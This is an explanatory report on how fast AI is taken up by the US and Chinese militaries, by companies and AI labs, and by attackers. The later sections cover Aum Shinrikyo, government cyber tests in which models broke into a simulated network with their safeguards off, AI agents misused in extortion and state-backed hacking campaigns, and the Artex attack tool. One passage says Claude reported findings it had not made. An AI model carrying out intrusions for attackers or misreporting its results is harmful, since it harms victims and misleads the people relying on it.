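*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) examines what keeps working AI from being widely used in the military, with autonomous drones as its case. Jake Steckler, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI who previously flew for the US Army, drew on his own service and on interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, company staff and academics. He sorts the obstacles into eight classes.

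| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | What he expects in a war with an equal power |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
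| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator program promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Much faster |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to disappear |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times more to build without Chinese parts | Output rises, but shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips last for years |
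| Testing and evaluation | A robot helicopter first flew in 2013, and the Navy could not use it on operations until 2019 | Faster, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | A warship captain in combat delayed an AI update because of doubts about using it | Still slow, because units must retrain and reorganize |
| Oversight | Aircrews in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep control |

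The Army's fitness test is his most memorable example of peacetime delay. In 2013 the Army began to develop a replacement for its old test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It tried out a six-event version in 2017 and made it official in 2022. Problems persisted, Congress got involved, and the Army introduced another test in June 2025, twelve years after it started. The test affected every soldier, so many people had a reason to object, even though the science was not especially difficult. Maven at first affected only a few specialists, who could try it without anyone else's agreement.

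A more revealing case comes from Steckler's own unit. In 2014 the Army began to pair Apache attack helicopters with an aging reconnaissance drone, the Shadow. The drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache handled easily. Infantry units had valued it for reconnaissance, but helicopter crews found it a burden, and some left it behind when they deployed. The Army kept the program until 2025 anyway and was still publishing papers praising it months after announcing its end. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion, partly for its dedication to the pairing. The officers who knew that the pairing did not work had no good way to say so and were winning awards for persevering. An order to adopt AI everywhere could easily produce the same behavior.

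Steckler's method explains well how a delay happens, but it cannot show which barrier matters most. He chose vivid failures, and physical drones face manufacturing problems that software does not. He also describes a success, a cheap attack drone called LUCAS. Its maker, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. His view of what war would change is a reasoned forecast, and it fits the history of the atomic bomb, where danger sped up production much more than it sped up doctrine.

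Steckler would keep two of the barriers, testing and oversight, in a modernized form. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often jammed, and engine problems destroyed more of its B-29 bombers in the Second World War than the enemy did. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks, but those drones are so cheap that soldiers can stop using a bad one. Steckler would accept such field tests for simple systems and require much more testing of complex ones. He also wants a human commander to remain accountable for the use of force. He notes that slow procurement kills people too, as when delays of several years in supplying mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan led to hundreds of deaths.

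### Faster approval without faster evaluation

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI Acceleration Strategy that targeted several of these barriers. It created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any rule on testing, contracts or hiring that is not written into law. It also gave the department 30 days to adopt leading AI models after their release. In June a presidential memorandum repeated the demand for speed and required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but it named no office to check this and provided no money for the checks.

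Kane and Chaudhry support much of the removal of rules, but they argue that a board that can waive rules cannot fix a shortage of engineers, computers or testers. In May 2025 the secretary of defense cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office, by about half according to Kane and Chaudhry and by nearly three-quarters according to Steckler. The office has since dropped almost 100 programs from its oversight list. A smaller team responsible for AI safeguards also lost staff. In May 2026 the department increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. It relies largely on those companies' own tests.

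Security approval shows how little a deadline can achieve alone. Certifying that a system is safe to connect to a military network can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers nobody reported a time under six months. By the time a model is approved, its developer has usually released a newer one. Kane and Chaudhry propose letting models onto networks provisionally and monitoring them continuously, without relaxing the separate check on whether a model does its job. They want independent centers to run that check by comparing the model with human analysts, and to repeat it for every new version.

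Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but their argument doesn't depend on unusual fears about it. Commanders avoid equipment they don't trust, as the warship captain did, so good tests can speed up adoption. Even with rules removed, the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating the strategy's main projects, and by mid-August it had said nothing about their progress.

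### China's army

Outsiders know much less about the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China's 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and PLA theorists have written about AI in war for years. Their writing describes what they hope to do, but gives little evidence of what Chinese units can do now. Steckler mentions reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and attacking its data centers. If the reports are accurate, the PLA is preparing to counter American systems like Maven as well as building its own.

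Sam Bresnick, an analyst at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for a 2024 study. Many of the Chinese experts who wrote them worried that the PLA lacked good data, reliable networks and adequate ways to test AI systems, and some questioned whether commanders could trust the results. The experts may have exaggerated these problems to win funding, but American officials have made almost identical complaints about their own forces.

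The PLA can give orders without persuading a legislature, and China makes most of the world's drones, so two of Steckler's barriers are probably lower there. But China has not fought a major war since 1979. Maven improved because soldiers used it in Somalia, in frequent exercises and in support of Ukraine, and told its developers what went wrong. The PLA can get such feedback only from exercises, and outsiders cannot tell how honestly its officers report failures in them.

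## Do companies and AI laboratories learn faster than armed forces did?

A programmer who asks an AI model for code usually knows within minutes whether it runs, while an army may wait years for a realistic test of a new method. This faster feedback is one of several reasons to expect companies to learn to use AI sooner than armies learned to use tanks. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check this expectation roughly for ordinary firms, experienced programmers and AI researchers.

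### Why software might be different

A software company can give all its customers a new model overnight, whereas a factory has to build tanks one at a time. The company can also change how customers use its models without teaching them anything. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024. For most of the next year, users had to pick such models from a menu, and few did. In August 2025, OpenAI's software began selecting a model automatically. Within days, according to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%.

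Trying out software also takes little time and money. The British army dissolved its Experimental Mechanized Force, partly to save money, before anyone could repeat the trial with better vehicles. A team that gets poor results from an AI tool has usually spent only an afternoon on it and can try again next month.

By the time an organization learns to use an AI tool, the tool may have improved. Early users of language models had to learn to ask for the reasoning before the answer. Later models do this without being asked, so people who started later never had to learn it. Weapons also improved while armies were adopting them, but much more slowly.

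AI can do some of the teaching. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, describes Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2025 study of an AI assistant for customer support agents. Its developers had trained it on the conversations of successful agents. It passed those agents' practices on to novices, whose productivity rose most. An army needs manuals, schools and years of drill to spread good practice like this. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to teach people to use Claude Code. Twenty-seven people rated their own skills on a five-point scale before and after. Beginners' ratings rose by 1.18 points and advanced users' by 0.46. These ratings may be unreliable, because programmers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them.

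### What still slows an organization down

Companies can copy a model cheaply, but people still have to reorganize their work to get the full benefit. Suppose a software team writes 50 changes a week and its senior members can review 60. If AI triples the writing, the team has 150 changes to review each week but can still release only 60, so its output rises by a fifth. To gain more, it must decide which changes can go out with less checking, or find another way to check them. Either way, the team has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, and it would still have to do so with a better model.

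Users usually remain responsible for work they do with AI. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A careful lawyer therefore has to look up every case, which uses up part of the time saved. Fast feedback is also less common outside programming. A lawyer may not learn for two years that a contract was badly drafted. Even a programmer who sees that the code runs today does not yet know whether colleagues will be able to maintain it.

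Rapid improvement also means that people may never finish learning one tool before the next replaces it. For example, a team might learn a tenth of what it does not yet know about its current model each month, and get a new model every four months. If each new model makes half of the team's knowledge useless, the team will never know more than about 51% of what there is to know. If only a tenth becomes useless, it reaches about 84%. The twenty-year lag Trevor Dupuy described came to an end because the machine gun stayed much the same. With AI, the assimilation lag could shrink to a few months but never disappear, although the team's results would keep improving as long as the models did.

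### The argument over "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They distinguish among progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, people's use of the products, and the reorganization needed to benefit from that use. Methods can improve very fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganization to happen only as fast as human institutions can change, as it did with electricity, so that AI transforms the economy over decades.

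"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety concerns will slow the uptake of AI most where mistakes are costly. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. After a few experiences like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next product slowly.

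Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that people have taken up AI unusually fast. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of ChatGPT's release, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But a computer cost thousands of dollars, and a chatbot is free to try. The research behind the 40% figure also estimated that people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

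Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already using chatbots in medicine, law and government without waiting for their institutions to approve. That is a fair point about adoption, but a doctor can privately ask a chatbot for a second opinion without any change in how the hospital is organized.

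His colleagues' other argument is harder to answer. In their scenario *AI 2027*, AI first speeds up AI research. The laboratory builds the model, employs its users and decides how they may use it, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone else. If research then goes much faster, the resulting systems might be able to do whole jobs without waiting for offices to reorganize around them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because they think much useful knowledge comes only from real-world experience outside the laboratory.

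In late 2025, members of both camps wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. So they disagree less about how offices change than about how soon AI will work without offices having to change. The history of armies is mainly relevant to how offices change. Judging by that history, ordinary firms should gain slowly from AI, while AI laboratories could gain much faster. There is now evidence for both.

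### What business surveys count

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI recently. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter had, with the share above 60% in computing and publishing, and that use was rising gradually. The survey gives every firm equal weight, whether it is a plumber's business or a bank. It also counts any recent use as adoption, much as one might count an army as a tank force once it has ten tanks.

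Even by that standard, most American firms had not adopted AI four years after ChatGPT's release. The leading military powers took five to ten years, on average, to follow the first adopter of a weapon, so the typical firm is not obviously quicker, though software companies clearly are. Some of the firms counted as non-adopters may have little use for AI, and some have staff who use it without the owner's knowledge.

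Gallup surveyed employees instead, for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day. About seven in ten of those who use AI at work do so less than daily, which suggests that most of them do not have jobs that have been rebuilt around it.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, comes closest to measuring results. It found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, little changed from 39% in McKinsey's 2025 survey. This looks like widespread adoption with little assimilation, but the survey question can miss improvement. A company whose gain grows from 1% of profit to 10% answers "yes" both times. Competition can also lead companies to pass the benefit to customers as lower prices instead of keeping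 it as profit.

Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, blames the organizations. He argues that a project must pass six stages: choosing a model, connecting it to the company's data, setting up oversight, redesigning the work, getting staff to use it and turning that use into profit. If 60% of the projects that reach each stage pass it, just under 5% (0.6⁶) pass all six. A 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that about the same share of company AI pilots had a measurable effect on profit. The study drew on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments.

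The match proves little, because Costa's survival rates are illustrations. Any six stages with the same rates would give the same answer, even if one of them were "the model makes too many mistakes". Costa works for HCLTech, a company that helps businesses install such systems, and developed the idea from projects he worked on. He accepts that small firms with simple data face fewer of these obstacles, and that the quality of the model may matter more for them. The multiplication is still useful for showing how little a firm may gain by fixing one stage. If it raises one stage's survival rate from 60% to 90%, its overall success rate rises from under 5% to only about 7%.

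### Two trials with experienced programmers

Surveys depend on people knowing how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether they do. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on large open-source projects, where they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When allowed AI, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

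Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterward they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The programmers could see within minutes whether their code worked, but they could have gone on for years without learning how long the tasks would have taken without AI. Similarly, nobody in Percy Scott's navy knew its shooting was poor until one ship did much better.

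The result applies to experts working on code they knew very well, where AI had the least to add. It also applies only to the models of early 2025. METR started a larger trial that August with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, these ten finished tasks about 18% faster, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were about 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower.

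METR thought the true gains were probably larger than the trial measured, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and this had begun to skew the results. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so METR decided to change the trial's design.

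If the direction of the change is right, the returning programmers went from losing time to saving it in less than a year, which is faster than any army in the historical record learned to use a major weapon. But the models and tools improved a great deal over the same period, so the programmers themselves may have learned very little.

Time saved is also a poor measure of benefit, because programmers may use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A neater chart for an internal report, for example, might take a tenth of the time it would take without AI and still be worth almost nothing. METR (2026) therefore asked programmers in a large survey that May to estimate gains in value separately from gains in speed, defining value as what the programmers, their team or its leaders would find valuable.

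### The fastest learners

OpenAI's staff can talk to the people who trained the model, and they pay nothing to use it. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed usage records from Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing whole tasks to AI agents. Nearly everyone at the company used Codex by mid-2026, at about the time that fewer than half of the Pentagon's employees used any AI. In June the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with the company's AI tools as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much. So increased use had spread well beyond programmers in seven months. Outside OpenAI, uptake was lower and more uneven, though more than a tenth of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

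Most of the authors work for OpenAI, and two others were paid contractors. Their figures also measure activity, and an agent can generate a lot of text without making progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that the company's researchers made only modest use of agents in January, but that by mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. OpenAI too has tried to measure success, by having a model examine the tasks that researchers had handed over and estimate how many had succeeded. The estimate leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so it may be too high or too low.

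The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finished tasks without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise may not be due entirely to better agents.

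The researchers evidently find the agents useful. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. Some of OpenAI's evidence about daily work is harder to inflate than a survey answer. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and in 2026 attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them.

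Few companies could copy this. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI pays less than list price, but an ordinary firm would pay close to it. The laboratory moves fast partly because it has resources that others lack and fewer people to persuade.

Research as a whole may not have sped up as much as these figures suggest. OpenAI does not expect it to speed up that much, because the work agents do badly takes up a growing share of everyone's time. People still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents produced. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had more computers to run them on.

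Public records of progress give a partial check. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked at how quickly people were setting new records in various fields. The discovery of software vulnerabilities and of new mathematical results had clearly sped up. Records for training small AI models efficiently had not, even though some of the latest came from language models. METR found this puzzling, because in January 2026 other researchers had used a simple model and very little money to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried. A cheap method that works but that few people use is what a capability overhang should look like. But five successes may be a poor guide to how the method does on other problems, and the public record leaves out whatever the laboratories keep private.

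### Is the unused capability really there?

Slow uptake is evidence of an overhang only if the models could do the work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this by giving models jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools, as a person would. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee.

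*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published three weeks later, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

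A manager at Epoch who declined to replace an employee with these models would therefore not be overlooking anything. This weakens the simplest version of the overhang, in which today's models could take over whole jobs if companies let them. A smaller version still holds, because work that meets four-fifths of a demanding standard can save a lot of time if somebody competent finishes it, and two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. A better setup might also have gotten more out of the same models.

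Hong's results also count against Costa's claim that the leading models are now nearly interchangeable. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores but were 17 points apart on real work. A company that chose the weaker model based on benchmarks could easily blame its own staff for the model's mistakes.

Results for freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on a real project, in areas such as architecture or video, is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index began, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model Epoch tested. The Center had also given the newer models better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps,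 so the sixfold rise reflects both better models and better elicitation.

### Learning by users or better models?

Nearly every figure so far is flawed because it mixes the effect of users gaining experience with the effect of the models improving. Historians of the machine gun can separate the two effects more easily. The gun of 1918 was much like the gun of 1890, so when armies got better results with it, they must have learned to use it better.

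Separating them requires holding the model fixed and tracking the results over time. OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks provide two of the four values this would need.

| | March's model | October's model |
|---|---|---|
| March's researchers and methods | 23% | *a* |
| October's researchers and methods | *b* | 46% |

Learning alone adds *b* − 23 points, and a better model alone adds *a* − 23. If, for example, *b* were 30% and *a* were 35%, learning alone would add 7 points and the better model alone 12, for a total of 19. Success actually rose by 23 points. The other four would come from the combination of skilled people and a better model, so it would be meaningless to credit them to either one.

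A laboratory could estimate both missing numbers by replaying old work. It would save the requests that researchers made in March, restore the files to their state at the time, and run the requests on October's model to get *a*. Running October's requests on March's model would give *b*. This method suits tasks that agents do without help, because nobody has to imitate a researcher stepping in halfway. The estimate of *b* would include any change in which tasks researchers delegate, which is reasonable because knowing what to delegate is a large part of the skill.

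A few studies come close to holding the AI model fixed. The models hardly changed during METR's first trial, which compared programmers by how many hours they had used Cursor and found no clear improvement over roughly the first 50 hours. Speed seemed to improve after that, but the data came from only one programmer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer support agents month by month after they got the assistant. Most of the gain came in the first month and a little more in the second, after which performance leveled off. That would be extremely fast learning for an army, but the agents kept their old jobs and only got good suggestions while doing them.

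Another approach is to compare new and experienced users of the same model on the same day. Anthropic did this in *Learning curves*, a March 2026 report on how people use Claude. Those who had used Claude for at least six months had more success, even after Anthropic adjusted for differences in their tasks. Practice may have helped them, but people who get little out of Claude tend to stop using it, so the experienced group would look better even if nobody had learned anything.

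Self-reports do not settle the question either. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, asked 313 university students to describe how their skill with AI had changed, and interviewed 18. Many said they now wrote more specific prompts and checked answers more selectively, but some gave part of the credit to better tools. Students found it harder to get better at judging AI's output than at other skills, and judging output is the skill a company most needs before it can relax its checks.

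None of these studies followed an organization as it rebuilt its work around a single, unchanging general-purpose model, so there is no figure for AI comparable to Dupuy's twenty years. The indirect evidence suggests that better models explain much of the recent progress. Epoch's best score rose from 65% to 82% in three weeks, too short a time for its staff to have learned much, although small changes in the tests could account for some of the rise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that models are quickly gaining the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

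Companies also retire old models, often within a year or two, which leaves little time to run the missing experiment. An organization could avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and keep. It would give the same model to several similar departments, let some of them reorganize their work, and count each department's output every month for a year.

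## Do attackers and small groups have a shorter delay?

Criminals can download an open-weight model as easily as a company can, and they need nobody's permission to use it, so they might learn faster than the organizations they attack. By late 2026 there was good evidence that some hackers had, but small groups have also failed badly with technologies that seemed within their reach.

### Why a small group might learn faster

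A new group has few people whose careers depend on an older method, as Horowitz argued in his disputed study of suicide bombing. A small group also avoids most of the wait for approval, because it has no procurement office and accepts no legal duty to the people its mistakes hurt.

Attackers can also use tools that would be far too unreliable for anybody else. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

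1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A tool that fails 99 times in 100 is useless for diagnosing patients, but an attacker who tries it on 500 targets has a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, because victims warn one another, but an attacker can still use a much less reliable tool than a hospital can.

Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, described another difference in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. New firms replace old ones that don't change, but no country founds ten navies and lets nine fail. Danzig was explaining why the Pentagon changes slowly, but criminals resemble businesses in this respect. Many small gangs try different methods and others copy the successful ones, so criminals as a whole can learn even if most gangs learn nothing.

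### Why it might learn more slowly

A small group is usually short of skilled people. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army Cyber Institute argues, in an article for the Modern War Institute, that new ideas in AI spread between countries within months, but engineers who can fit a general model to a particular job remain scarce. He was writing about armies, but a gang has even more trouble hiring these engineers because it cannot advertise openly.

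Secrecy also makes honest testing difficult. An army can ask officers from other units to judge a trial, but a criminal group risks arrest if it shows its work to outsiders.

Many groups also have no need for a new method. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) complained that significant incidents still happen because organizations neglect the fundamentals. A gang that earns good money from stolen passwords has little reason to spend months learning another method.

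### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had more money and time than most violent groups. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Yet its attempts to use biological weapons, which began in 1990, apparently harmed nobody.

Japanese authorities showed little interest in the program because it had caused no casualties. The best account comes from interviews that Danzig and his colleagues later held with senior Aum members, some on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their study, summarizes it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The members were recalling events from many years before, so some details remain uncertain.

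The head of the program was a trained scientist, but his experience was in a neighboring field. He lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing a job and can rarely get from a book. The cult also avoided ordinary suppliers because it feared the police would trace its purchases.

A group can make up for missing skills if it tests its work and corrects what fails. The Aum cult had the quick feedback that a peacetime army lacks, but ignored it. It tested its first product and saw no effect, and members who were accidentally exposed stayed healthy, but it attacked with the product anyway. When it tried again a few years later, it began large-scale production of a new product without evidence that this one worked either.

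Work on the weapons started and stopped largely at the whim of the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. After police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in late 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed. Members also pursued plasma guns and earthquake machines, and tended to neglect technical difficulties. When the biological attacks kept failing, Asahara concluded that the American government had exaggerated the danger of such weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

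About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, and many workers at the production sites probably did not know what they were making. This secrecy protected the cult from informers but left very few people who could notice mistakes. Those few had already taken part in serious crimes, which made it hard for them to leave.

Aum did eventually learn to use chemical weapons, which it had worked on in parallel. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Its earlier failures had few consequences for the group. Police had taken samples near one of its buildings after neighbors complained of a smell, but nobody analyzed them until after the subway attack.

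Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes Aum's failure as a sign that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed. Bleek gives about equal weight to this difficulty and to the cult's own bungling, and warns that a later group might be more competent. One case isn't enough to tell which of them is right. But Aum had money, scientists and strong motivation, and still failed for years. It also disregarded its own tests, so it isn't clear that better technical advice would have helped.

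### What AI models can do in hacking tests

Hackers avoid most of Aum's problems. An attempt costs little, the attacker usually learns at once whether it succeeded, and anybody can copy a program that works.

The AI models available to attackers and small groups have improved quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests such models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

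On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from its hardest test yet, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that this one had no planted way in and that its design had passed a security review. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results for three OpenAI models:

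| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The fastest run got through it in 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks.

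Real attackers would face more obstacles. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching.

The lack of a security team in the British test may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate evaluation by a security company, gave GPT-6 Astra 52% on evasion, which broadly means avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was therefore much better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection, and the British test measured only breaking in.

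Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical", one level above its rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. It defines "Critical" partly as the ability to break into many hardened real-world systems without human help. The British institute says its results support the rating. The two evaluations may not conflict, because a company network usually offers more ways in than a single hardened system.

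### The first documented uses

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using language models, mostly for research, translation and simple programming. These hackers had adopted AI but were still working much as before.

Anthropic reported a more serious case in August 2025, in which a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. That November, the company described a campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but only a few attacks succeeded. Its results sometimes included things it had not found, so the hackers had to check them.

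Claude Code was first released in February 2025, and the first documented case of serious misuse followed within about six months. The true delay may have been shorter, because developers can see only what happens on their own systems, so their reports will not include a hacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

### How one tool spread

AI-assisted attacks became much more common about a year later, after a convenient free tool called Artex came out. It lets almost any language model carry out many stages of a break-in. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that a Chinese security engineer developed Artex and released it in August 2026. Software of this kind is meant for people who test their own defenses, and the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with Artex.

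The FBI dates malicious use of Artex to at least August, the same month. In an alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI says that Artex lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once, and that some break-ins reached privileged access in less than three hours. Attackers used Artex against South Korean financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

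*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Britain, where the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to tools like Artex, combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones.

Such a tool can matter as much as a better model. In the AI Security Institute's comparison on a standard programming test, even the strongest new models with only basic supporting software had not matched the best agents built on the previous generation. The advantage of good supporting software seemed to be shrinking by 2025, but it helps explain how one release could give thousands of people access to a capability that models already had.

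The attackers also had little new to learn. The NCSC says they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. In this respect Artex resembled copper sheathing, which let the Royal Navy sail faster without learning a new way to fight.

The developer removed the original software in October, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. One count found 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the count does not show how many attackers there were.

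### Why the share of exploited flaws has not risen

The share of security flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% in 2026, even as the number of recorded flaws rose. This widely cited statistic seems to suggest that attackers have changed little. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI.

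If the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. Attackers have also had less time to exploit the newest flaws, and each exploited flaw counts once, however many victims it is used against.

Many AI-assisted attacks do not involve a newly recorded flaw. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI agent can find in minutes. This may explain why the agency's statements in November seem inconsistent. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of discovered flaws. Three weeks later,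 the NCSC described an increase in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. Both can be true if the attackers were mainly using old weaknesses. Victims also take time to notice and report an attack, so some of the autumn's attacks were probably still unknown in early November.

In 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and intense. It later forecast that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The attacks of autumn 2026 look like an early form of this, but nobody has published a count of them. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks, but ThreatRoundup points out that it gave no count of incidents.

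### The Binance theft

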